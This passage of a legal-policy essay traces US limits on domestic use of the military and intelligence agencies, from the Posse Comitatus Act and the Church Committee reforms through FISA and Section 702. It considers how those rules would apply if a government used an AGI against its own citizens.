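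### A law with almost no prosecutions

The Act is a criminal statute, but the Congressional Research Service counts only "a handful of known prosecutions" since 1878. Violations have occasionally led a court to exclude evidence, dismiss charges or allow a civil suit. The service concludes that compliance comes mostly from the military's self-restraint. Prosecutions are rare because only the Justice Department could bring a case, and it answers to the president who probably gave the order. It would also have to prove that the defendant broke the law willfully, which is hard if government lawyers had said that the order was legal.

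The military's self-restraint has mattered a good deal. When Trump called up the California National Guard on 7 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, an official at Army North told a briefing that federalised troops could not do law enforcement, and everyone present agreed. The training slides for the deployment listed twelve forbidden functions.

Then an instruction came, in one witness's words, "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department that four of the twelve (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) fell under a constitutional exception, on the grounds that the president has inherent power to protect federal property, personnel and functions. At first nobody put this in writing. The troops had been trained to report violations of the Act, but there is no record that any of them did. They had little reason to, since their superiors had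 told them their actions were lawful.

Soldiers accompanied about three-quarters of immigration enforcement operations in the Los Angeles area through mid-July. In Mecca, over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, more than 300 troops supported about 200 federal agents in a drug raid where nobody had identified a specific threat. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the deployment, objected to a plan to put military vehicles in MacArthur Park on Father's Day, and a senior Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. Defense Secretary Hegseth approved a revised operation, which took place three weeks later. The only risk planners recorded in calling it off was that the federal government might look less responsive.

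### Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland in court

California's lawsuit, *Newsom v. Trump*, raised the separate questions of whether Trump could legally take over the National Guard and whether the troops then violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

On the second question, Breyer held a three-day trial and ruled against the government on 2 September 2025. He found that the troops had set up roadblocks and perimeters, that their presence exerted power over the public, and that they had joined operations in such numbers that they pervaded the civilian agents' work. He rejected the claimed protective power because the Act recognises only express exceptions. He reasoned that an implied one would let a president send soldiers along with any federal employee whose job carried some risk, including a tax inspector. The government had some support from an 1895 Supreme Court case about a railway strike that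 had stopped the mail. The Court wrote that the army was available to compel obedience to the nation's laws, but it was not deciding whether a president could send the army without Congress's authorisation.

The ruling has had little practical effect so far. In December, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said the ruling was on hold during the government's appeal. In January, the Ninth Circuit (2026) paused the appeal until the related cases were finished.

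Trump had taken over the Guard under Section 12406, a statute that lets a president call it up in an invasion, in a rebellion or the danger of one, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Breyer ruled against him within days. The Ninth Circuit suspended that decision because it thought courts should ask only whether the president had a plausible basis and acted in good faith. Breyer later complained that a president could meet this standard by pointing to widespread tax avoidance.

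The Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in *Trump v. Illinois*, a case about a deployment around Chicago. On 23 December 2025 it refused to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued. It thought "regular forces" probably meant the regular military, so a president could use this part of the statute only where the military could lawfully execute the laws and still wasn't enough. The Posse Comitatus Act helped block the deployment, though almost nobody is prosecuted under it, because it makes such situations rare and the government had not identified an authority that covered Illinois. The ruling was preliminary and did not restrict the Insurrection Act.

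The government then dropped its request to keep control of the last Guard members in California. Only about 100 of some 4,000 remained there by December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants appellants reply in support of motion to dismiss* (2026). The Ninth Circuit (2026) recorded that troops from a blocked deployment in Portland, Oregon, went to Texas to demobilise. In February, the court dismissed the Oregon appeals at the government's request.

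The government wanted to drop its California appeal too, but the judges ruled anyway on 23 October 2026, holding by two to one that the Los Angeles call-up was unlawful. *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful* (2026) reports that they found the claim of a rebellion outside any "range of honest judgment". The dissenting judge objected that the court should not have decided an appeal the government no longer wanted. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the ruling had little practical effect because the troops had left months before, but he values it for confirming that courts can review such call-ups and owe the president only limited deference. This will matter for the next deployment, although it took 16 months to establish.

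The administration has also looked for other ways around the Act. Cushing and Masnick, in *posse comitatus*, a collection of Techdirt news posts, describe how it declared large "national defense areas" near the Mexican border, where soldiers can arrest people for trespassing on what is now military land. In September 2026 they reported on a Justice Department memo that found it legal for soldiers to arrest migrants. That month McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, proposed replacing the scattered laws on domestic deployment with a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

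### An AGI in the Defense Department

If the Army ran an AGI, the Act would most clearly forbid using it to control drones or robots that block streets, disperse crowds or detain people, because that is compulsory power whether or not a human soldier is present. The Act would probably also forbid using it to run criminal investigations for a city's police from start to finish. The pervasiveness test might restrict an AGI more than soldiers, because a system that did most of the detective work on every case in the city would surely pervade the work of the police, while one officer's help with a drug case did not.

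Ranking residents by how likely they are to organise a protest is a harder case. If the Army made the ranking at the request of police who were planning arrests, the residents would have a good argument under *Dreyer*. If it made the ranking to protect a nearby base and then passed it on to the police, the government would have the stronger case. If the Army lent the system to the police and let them run the ranking themselves, the AGI would resemble the armoured vehicles at Wounded Knee, which most of the judges accepted.

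The Act also covers only five named services within the Defense Department. The National Security Agency and the defense secretary's office belong to none of them. An AGI that the secretary's office rented from a private company might therefore fall outside the criminal statute. Department rules extend similar limits to civilian staff, but a secretary can rewrite those rules.

The phrase "execute the laws" leaves another gap. An official who uses a military AGI to write campaign messages, or to find embarrassing facts about a senator, isn't executing any law. Doing so may break other laws, but the Posse Comitatus Act was written to stop soldiers from acting as police. It barely applies to soldiers doing campaign work, or to watching people only to know what they are doing, as the Army did in the 1960s.

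An AGI would also weaken the self-restraint on which the Act depends. In Los Angeles, the people who knew the rule included the official at the first briefing and the general who objected to the Father's Day plan. They did not stop the deployment, but the general got one operation postponed and changed, and both later testified in court. If an AGI did the planning, there might be no one to object or testify, and no account of the planning unless someone had required the system to keep records.

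## The rules that followed the Church Committee

The Army was one of several agencies that kept files on lawful political activity in the 1960s. In January 1975, after newspapers reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans inside the United States, the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to investigate the intelligence agencies. The rules that Congress and the executive branch wrote around that time are the nearest American precedent for a ban on domestic use of state-controlled AGI, because they cover surveillance and the disruption of political activity, whereas the Posse Comitatus Act deals mainly with force.

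### Files, letters and telegrams

FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The Bureau investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for over 25 years in search of Communist connections, though a report from the first year had found that the NAACP tended to "steer clear of Communist activities". When a field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist.

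From 1956 to 1971 the FBI also tried to break up groups it considered dangerous, under secret programmes called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"). The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 approved actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery, tried to get them fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers. They sent King a tape recorded by microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

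The five programmes had official targets, such as the Communist Party and "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups", but the Bureau applied the labels loosely. It classed King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a hate group, and nobody at the Bureau could define the "New Left" except as "more or less an attitude". FBI witnesses said the Bureau turned to covert action in the first programme because Supreme Court rulings had made it nearly impossible to prosecute Communist Party members.

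The CIA and the FBI also opened people's letters. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes twelve such programmes between 1940 and 1973, the longest running for 26 years. The CIA photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters and built a computer index of almost 1.5 million names from them. Its officers knew that opening the mail was a crime. The committee found that the CIA's director of security had approved a plan in 1962 for the agencies to deny everything if the New York programme came to light and, if that failed, to find a scapegoat.

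The National Security Agency (NSA) had the largest programme, SHAMROCK, under which three telegraph companies handed over copies of millions of international telegrams. The Army started it in August 1945, and the NSA continued it until May 1975. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, analysts in later years reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The companies' lawyers warned that the arrangement would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies went ahead after seeking a promise that the attorney general would protect them from lawsuits. Officials renewed their assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for them again. The agency was reading Americans' telegrams as well as those of foreign governments, but the companies did not ask whether it was doing so.

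The NSA used watch lists of names and phrases to pick out messages. From 1967 other agencies added Americans who were active in the antiwar and civil rights movements, officially to find out whether foreigners were directing them. In 1969 the NSA gave this work the codename MINARET and extended it to Americans whose activities might cause civil disturbances, whether or not a foreigner was involved. By 1973 about 1,200 American names had been added, some 950 of them submitted by the FBI. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports, kept its own name off them, and found no significant foreign support for the dissidents.

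The Church Committee cited an estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that only 1.3 percent of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. The FBI objected that the estimate neglected its investigations of groups. FBI informants had also prevented some serious violence, including a planned ambush of police officers. The committee therefore wanted to limit domestic intelligence to hostile foreign agents and people who might commit violence, rather than abolish it.

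In a random sample of the FBI's cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. The cost of labour therefore limited the Bureau much as it limited the Army. An AGI could do some of an informant's work without that labour, by joining a group's online conversation under a false name.

### How the CIA read its charter

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, had already denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and internal security functions. Members of Congress had worried about creating an American secret police.

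The agency got around this limit by looking for foreign influence, which was plainly its business. President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the riots and antiwar protests, and in August 1967 the CIA set up a group to find out, later known as Operation CHAOS. President Ford later appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to examine the CIA's domestic activities. The commission's *Special Operations Group* explains that nobody could tell whether an American protester had foreign backers without first learning who the protester was and whom they knew. The CIA therefore justified keeping files on 7,200 American citizens and an index of more than 300,000 people and organisations as part of its search for foreign influence.

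The CIA repeatedly reported finding no significant foreign connection. The White House treated each report as a sign of gaps in the search and demanded more, and the group's staff grew to 52.

The agency also distinguished between spying on Americans deliberately and learning about them incidentally. It recruited people to spend time in the New Left at American schools, picking up its jargon and making acquaintances, before it sent them to spy abroad. Case officers repeatedly told these recruits about the limits on what they could do at home, but also asked what they had seen, partly to test how accurately they reported. The officers passed the reports to CHAOS, whose staff indexed anything they thought significant.

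In February 1969, CIA director Richard Helms sent Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a study of student unrest that included a section on American students. Helms warned him that the section covered "an area not within the charter of this Agency" and that it would be most embarrassing if anyone found out about it.

The charter had some effect. In 1968 Helms rejected a plan to place agents in American peace and Black Power groups because it seemed to exceed the agency's jurisdiction. In early 1973 the CIA stopped helping the NSA monitor telephone calls for drug investigators, after its general counsel had advised that the interceptions were illegal. The NSA, which had no charter from Congress, continued the monitoring for several more months. The CIA's charter worked when a senior official or lawyer applied it, but it set no penalty and gave nobody outside the agency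 a way to enforce it. The Church Committee found that CIA officers had deliberately kept the mail opening from their general counsel throughout the program's 20 years.

### The new rules

The committee asked Congress for statutes, but the executive branch had begun writing its own rules before the final report came out. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI in March 1976. The FBI could open a full domestic security investigation only if "specific and articulable facts" gave reason to believe that a person or group was or might be engaged in activities that involved force or violence and broke federal law. On an allegation alone, it could open a preliminary investigation, normally for 90 days, and use only mild methods such as checking its own files and questioning informants it already had. It could recruit new informants against a group only if it had the facts required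 for a full investigation. The Justice Department reviewed these investigations regularly.

The number of domestic security investigations fell from over 21,000 in 1973 to under 700 by late 1976. Much of the fall came before the guidelines, as publicity made the FBI cautious, but Levi also used the guidelines to end decades-old cases. In September 1976 he stopped the investigation of the Socialist Workers Party, a small party that the FBI admitted had committed no crimes. Senator Slotkin's 2026 bill on military AI uses the word "articulable", as Levi's guidelines did, but leaves out their requirement for facts.

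Congress created permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House in 1977. A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities, though the committees still depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. Congress also required judges to approve some wiretaps when it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978.

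President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in December 1981 to replace similar orders by Presidents Ford and Carter. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only in categories the order lists, such as public information, foreign intelligence, or incidental evidence of a crime. They must also follow procedures written by the agency's head and approved by the attorney general. Inside the country, they must use the least intrusive method feasible. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence there to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, which is roughly what CHAOS did. The order also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. This comes unusually close to banning the use of a state AGI for electoral advantage, but it would not stop a president's staff from openly using one to write campaign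 messages.

The executive order's effect depends heavily on the procedures that implement it. For over 30 years, the Defense Department's procedures counted electronic data as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, and other information only once an employee had received it for official use. The NSA could therefore store a huge number of messages without having "collected" them. If an AGI had read them all and shown an employee only three, the department could have argued that it had collected only those three. A 2016 revision closed most of this gap by counting information as collected when the agency receives it. The order's text allowed both versions, and attorneys general approved both.

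The Privacy Act's ban on records of First Amendment activity, which Foushee's amendment relies on, is the oldest of these rules. Congress passed the act at the end of 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Law-enforcement agencies can exempt their files from much of the act but not from this ban, and people can sue agencies that violate it.

The main weakness is the exception for authorised law enforcement, and courts disagree about how far it goes. The D.C. Circuit held in 1996 that an agency could keep a record that was lawful when made. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the FBI also needed a current law-enforcement reason to keep such a record, and ordered the Bureau to delete a memo about the founder of an antiwar website. The Ninth Circuit's reading would matter a good deal if an agency had an AGI, because the AGI could find a use for every old file the agency had kept.

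### From "articulable facts" to assessments

Attorneys general loosened Levi's guidelines three times. William French Smith replaced them in 1983 after critics complained that the guidelines made agents wait too long before looking into violent groups. Smith dropped the requirement for specific and articulable facts and let the FBI investigate when facts or circumstances "reasonably indicate" that two or more people were pursuing political or social goals at least partly through violent crime. Advocating violence could be enough to start an investigation, unless there was clearly no prospect of harm.

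The FBI could also avoid the domestic guidelines by calling a case foreign. From 1983 to 1985 it used separate, mostly secret guidelines for international terrorism to investigate the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador, which opposed Reagan's policy in Central America. The investigation spread to field offices across the country, but agents found no terrorism. The FBI's director later admitted serious failings and disciplined six employees. As with CHAOS, a suspected foreign link gave the government a reason to watch Americans who opposed its policy.

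After the attacks of September 11, Attorney General John Ashcroft argued that the guidelines barred agents from places where any member of the public could go. His 2002 version let agents attend public events and search the internet to detect terrorism, even without a lead. They could keep what they learned only if it related to possible crime or terrorism.

Michael Mukasey loosened the rules the most, in 2008. He wanted one set of rules for crime, terrorism and espionage, and an FBI that looked for threats before anyone reported them. His guidelines created the "assessment", which requires an authorised purpose, such as preventing terrorism, but no particular factual basis for suspicion. In an assessment, agents can search government and commercial databases, interview people, recruit informants and follow someone in public. They may not investigate solely to monitor activity that the First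 Amendment protects. According to FBI figures, the bureau opened more than 82,000 assessments of people and groups in the two years to March 2011, and about 3,300 found enough to justify further investigation.

A 2010 report by the Justice Department's inspector general examined FBI investigations conducted under the earlier rules between 2001 and 2006. The investigations touched on Greenpeace, the animal rights group PETA, the Catholic Worker movement, a Quaker activist and the Thomas Merton Center, a peace group in Pittsburgh. The inspector general did not find that the FBI had chosen these targets for their political views. But some investigations had a weak factual basis, and some went on too long. Agents had also classified trespassing and vandalism at protests as possible terrorism, which put some activists on a terrorist watch list.

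In the Pittsburgh case, a supervisor sent a new agent to photograph an antiwar rally in 2002 because it was a slow day at the office. When the photographs became public, FBI officials falsely said that the agent had been looking for a terrorism suspect, and the FBI's director unknowingly gave Congress inaccurate testimony about it. Under the 2008 guidelines, a supervisor who wrote down a plausible interest in terrorism could have sent the agent without suspecting anyone. An agency with spare AGI capacity would have the resources for such assignments every day.

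### The 2025 memorandum on political violence

On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-7. The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) bases its case on recent attacks, including the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that month, two attempts on Trump's life during the 2024 campaign, and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before the signing. It attributes the violence to organised campaigns and concludes that investigators must pursue the networks and their funding before anyone is killed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) states that the aim is to "investigate, disrupt, and dismantle" every stage of political violence.

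The memorandum gives the lead to the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which are FBI-run teams of federal and local officers. They are to:

- investigate possible federal crimes that involve recruiting or radicalising people for political violence;
- investigate the funders of organisations that aid such crimes, and those organisations' officers and employees;
- investigate nonprofits, and Americans with close foreign ties, that break foreign-agent or money-laundering laws by funding groups that encourage domestic terrorism.

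The Treasury is to trace the money, and the tax service is to check tax-exempt groups. The attorney general may also recommend groups for the label "domestic terrorist organization". On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal prosecutors and law-enforcement agencies instructions for carrying all this out, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*.

Civil-liberties groups object mainly to the breadth of these categories. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum in effect adds nonprofits and activists to the president's list of the "enemy within". The memorandum names beliefs including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender as common threads in the violence. It also includes trespass and civil disorder among politically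 motivated terrorist acts. Federal law defines domestic terrorism much more narrowly, as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to coerce civilians or the government. Congress has created a procedure for designating foreign terrorist organisations but not domestic ones, so the new label's legal effect is unclear.

The government can answer that the memorandum orders investigations of crimes, and that agencies must follow the law in carrying it out. The memorandum is also public and relies heavily on prosecution, so defendants can challenge the evidence in court, which the targets of COINTELPRO could not do. This answer is weaker for people whom agents watch but prosecutors never charge. One COINTELPRO supervisor explained that "you are going to prevent violence" if "you have smaller groups". Investigating a group's donors and employees can also shrink it, even if nobody is charged.

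One clause requires the attorney general to identify "behaviors, fact patterns, recurrent motivations, or other indicia" common to the organisations behind these acts, so that investigators can find potential violence. A programmer could easily turn such a list into an AI scoring system. If the FBI used it to rank a city's residents by how likely they were to organise a disruptive protest, it could call the work an assessment. The rule against monitoring solely protected activity would probably not stop the FBI, because preventing terrorism would be a second purpose.

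### What an attorney general can rewrite

Congress never voted on any of the FBI guidelines. It considered a statutory charter for the Bureau in 1979 and 1980 but did not pass one, so each new attorney general could change the standard for investigating Americans by signing new guidelines. Guidelines also depend on the attorney general's control of the FBI, which has sometimes been weak. In 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, to abolish a list of people to detain in an emergency. Hoover renamed the list the Security Index and told his field offices not to mention it outside the Bureau, except to military intelligence. A former attorney general told the Church Committee that, as a matter of political reality, he couldn't have stopped COINTELPRO.

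Executive Order 12333 is no more secure. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived" it rather than violated it, and need not issue a new one. The public therefore could not tell from the order's text whether its ban on influencing American politics still applied.

Statutes have lasted better than the attorney general's guidelines. The Privacy Act's clause on First Amendment records still has its 1974 wording. But its exception covers "authorized" law-enforcement activity, and the guidelines largely determine what the FBI is authorized to do. When Mukasey authorized assessments without a factual basis, he gave the FBI an argument that it could also keep more records of people's politics.

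A statute also needs officials willing to enforce it. Opening mail was a federal crime throughout the CIA's programme, but the Justice Department prosecuted nobody for it. In 1980 the department won convictions against two former FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, for approving illegal break-ins at the homes of radicals' friends and relatives, but President Reagan pardoned both men the following year.

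A domestic-use ban would need to write Levi's factual standard into the statute and let people under government surveillance sue. It would also need to define its exceptions. If Congress forbade agencies to rank citizens by their politics "except in an authorised investigation", the attorney general would decide how much the ban covered.

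## Court approval for surveillance under FISA

Unlike the FBI's guidelines, FISA is a statute, so an attorney general cannot rewrite it. In 1972, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for wiretaps against purely domestic threats, but it did not decide what the government needs when it is looking for foreign spies. Congress answered that question by passing FISA in 1978, three years after the NSA stopped copying telegrams under SHAMROCK.

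### What the government has to show

FISA requires court orders for "electronic surveillance". The definition in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* has four parts:

- intercepting the calls or messages of a particular, known US person who is in the country, by deliberately targeting that person;
- tapping a wire inside the country for the contents of a communication to or from someone there, without the consent of any party;
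- deliberately intercepting a radio communication when the sender and all the intended recipients are in the country;
- installing a device in the country, such as a hidden microphone, to pick up information in other ways.

Every category in FISA's definition of electronic surveillance except the wire category applies only where people reasonably expect privacy and police would need a warrant. The NSA doesn't need an order from the FISA Court to tap a cable abroad to listen to foreigners, which is governed by Executive Order 12333 instead. The definition also covers only the acquisition of information, so an agency is not conducting electronic surveillance when it uses an AI system to read messages the agency already holds, although other parts of FISA limit what it may do with them.

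To get an order, a federal officer swears to an application that the attorney general has approved. The application must identify or describe the target and give facts to show that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account to be monitored. A senior official must certify that normal investigative methods would not work and that foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. (Before the Patriot Act of 2001, it had to be "the purpose".) One of 11 judges, whom the Chief Justice selects from the ordinary federal courts, then decides whether there is probable cause.

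"Foreign power" includes terrorist groups as well as governments. A US person generally counts as an agent only if they knowingly spy for a foreign power, or prepare sabotage or terrorism on its behalf. A judge may not find that a US person is an agent "solely upon the basis of activities protected by the first amendment", according to GovInfo's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (2025). The word "solely" weakens this protection less than it does in the 2026 bills on military AI, because the government must also persuade a judge that the speaker is working for a foreign power.

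An order against a US person lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to extend it. In an emergency the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply within seven days. If the judge then refuses, the government can use what it learned about Americans only with their consent or to deal with a threat to someone's life or safety.

FISA also requires agencies to follow "minimization procedures", which the attorney general adopts and the court reviews. These limit how much private information about US persons agencies may collect and keep, and bar them from sharing it unless they need to for foreign intelligence. However, agencies may keep and share evidence of a crime, so a wiretap on a suspected spy can lead to someone else being prosecuted for a tax offence.

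The judge usually hears only the government, so a misleading application can succeed. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, relying partly on research that Democrats had paid for. The Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to apply. Since 2024, applicants have had to identify and corroborate any information that comes solely from a political organisation, and attorneys at the court look for weaknesses in applications against US persons.

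These individual orders affect few people. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the orders covered 606 targets in 2025, including 49 US persons. In January 2025 the court rejected an FBI application because it did not show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place the FBI wanted to monitor. If an agency wanted an AGI to listen to the phone calls of everyone organising a protest, it would need to make a separate case against each organiser. The government's largest surveillance programmes since 2001 have all avoided this requirement.

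### Stellar Wind

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA Court. Under a programme codenamed Stellar Wind, the agency intercepted international calls and emails when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. It also collected phone and internet metadata in bulk. (Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.)

Federal law made FISA and the ordinary wiretap statutes the "exclusive means" for such interception. Even in a war declared by Congress, FISA allowed surveillance without a court order for only the first 15 days. That November, when the programme was already running, John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote an opinion arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence in defence of the country. Yoo's supervisor did not know about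 the programme, and the White House would not let the NSA's lawyers read the opinion.

Yoo's successors read it in 2003 and found serious mistakes. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify that the whole programme was lawful. Two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel signing in place of the attorney general. After Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, Bush backed down and suspended the bulk collection of internet metadata, which had worried the lawyers most. The suspension lasted about four months, because in July the FISA Court approved the collection under a section of FISA meant for recording the numbers a phone dials.

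The public learned of the warrantless interception in December 2005 from *The New York Times*, which had held the story for more than a year at the government's request. A federal judge ruled the programme unconstitutional in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own messages. Congress temporarily legalised a version of the interception in 2007. In 2008 it legalised a version for longer and protected the telephone companies that had helped from lawsuits. The Justice Department prosecuted none of the officials responsible, although FISA makes unauthorised surveillance a crime.

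A domestic-use ban could fail in the same way. A president's lawyers could conclude in secret that the ban unconstitutionally limits his powers, and the few officials who knew of their opinion would have to decide whether to resign. A clause making the ban the exclusive authority would not prevent this, because FISA had such a clause and it did not stop the president's lawyers. A duty to show Congress every such opinion within days might do more, since other government lawyers rejected Yoo's reasoning the first time they read it carefully.

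### How "relevant" came to mean every phone record

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA Court for business records and other "tangible things". A 2006 amendment required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". In May 2006, the court allowed the NSA to use Section 215 to collect the phone records of most of the country's callers, which the agency had been gathering under Stellar Wind. Large phone companies handed over daily lists of who had called whom, when, and for how long.

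The government admitted that almost all these calls had nothing to do with terrorism. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a complete set. The court accepted this argument but did not write an opinion explaining why until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked one of its orders to the press.

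The court did limit searches. An analyst could start only from a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. But for more than two years an NSA system automatically compared each day's new records with an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 2,000 had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in 2009 that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The NSA told him that nobody at the agency had understood how the whole system worked. For about six months afterwards, he made the agency get the court's approval before searching for a number, except in emergencies.

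In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. It called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", because investigators ordinarily request records about particular people or events, and no investigation covers everything. The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution.

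Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act less than a month later. The act ended bulk collection under Section 215 by requiring the government to name a "specific selection term", such as a person, account or phone number. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get records within two steps of contact from a number the FISA Court had approved. Even so, the NSA received more than 534 million call records in 2017 from orders covering only 40 targets, though that figure includes many duplicates. The NSA shut down the new programme in early 2019 after technical problems led it to receive records it had no right to. Section 215 expired in March 2020.

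An AGI could strengthen the government's old argument that phone records collected in bulk are relevant to investigations. Most of those records were useless to the NSA because no analyst would ever look at them. An AGI could examine them all and might find that many have a faint connection to an investigation. A ban that let the government analyse "relevant" data about Americans could therefore permit more analysis as the systems improved. The USA FREEDOM Act's test is safer because the agency has to name a specific person or thing before it gets the data.

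### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

By 2008 much of the world's email passed through American companies. The NSA could need an individual FISA order to read a message between two foreigners by tapping a cable in California. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA that year, removed this requirement for foreigners abroad.

The FISA Court now approves a programme once a year instead of approving each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want, and submit rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. Once the court has approved the rules, the agencies choose the targets themselves and direct American companies to hand over the targets' communications. A target must be a foreigner who is probably abroad and likely to have or receive foreign intelligence, but the agencies need not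 suspect them of wrongdoing. ODNI estimates that the number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

The court's yearly review places some limits on surveillance. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the CIA's and NSA's rules did not clearly require information about a US person to be necessary to foreign intelligence, not merely related to it. It approved a corrected version in April.

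If a foreign target in Istanbul emails a professor in Ohio, the government also gets the professor's side of the conversation, which agencies call incidental collection. They may not target the foreigner as a pretext for reading the professor's messages. But they can generally keep the messages for five years and, under certain conditions, search them by the professor's name or email address (a "query"). No judge has to approve the professor as a target, because only the foreigner is being targeted. In most cases the query doesn't need a judge's approval either, because the government already has the messages.

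The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. These targets made up about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, or some 10,600 people. This limits the FBI's access, though these targets can correspond with a great many Americans.

### Searches for protesters and donors

An FBI query of this data had to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers audited samples of the queries and reported violations to the FISA Court. In an opinion of April 2022, which the government published a year later, Judge Rudolph Contreras called the violations "persistent and widespread". They included queries about:

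- 133 people arrested in connection with unrest and protests in mid-2020, after police killed George Floyd;
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign;
- people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- crime victims and witnesses whose names appeared in police reports on homicides.

In the protest case, the FBI was checking whether it had any counterterrorism information about the people under arrest, but it had no specific reason to connect them with terrorism. The analyst who searched for the donors said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. The CIA had given the same reason for keeping files on antiwar activists under Operation CHAOS. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the analyst's search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a query. No public evidence shows that the results reached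 a rival campaign, but the FBI could search for a candidate's supporters in bulk, and one analyst's explanation was enough to start the search.

Contreras approved the programme for another year because the FBI had begun to change its systems, but he warned that he might have to restrict how many FBI staff could use the data. The following year he reported that compliance had improved, though analysts had made improper queries about a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. The state judge had complained to the FBI about a police chief's alleged civil rights violations.

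### Why the number of queries fell

The FBI used 119,383 search terms for US persons in 2022, according to the FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Associated Press's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) also put the total at nearly 120,000. The comparison in ODNI's 2026 report starts a year later, with 57,094 in the year to November 2023, 5,518 in the year to November 2024, and 7,413 in the year to November 2025.

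The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, passed in April 2024, requires FBI staff to take yearly training, opt in to including Section 702 data in a search, write down a reason before searching for a US person, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The act also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to meet litigation obligations or to prevent death or serious injury.

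Under the new rules, the FBI's deputy director must approve queries about elected officials, candidates, political organisations and journalists, and the FBI must normally notify congressional leaders when it searches for a member of Congress. The act keeps political appointees out of the approval process, but the FBI's director, whom the president appoints, chooses the deputy. In 2025 the deputy's job went to Dan Bongino, a pro-Trump podcast host. The safeguard may therefore depend more on who holds the job than on the act's wording.

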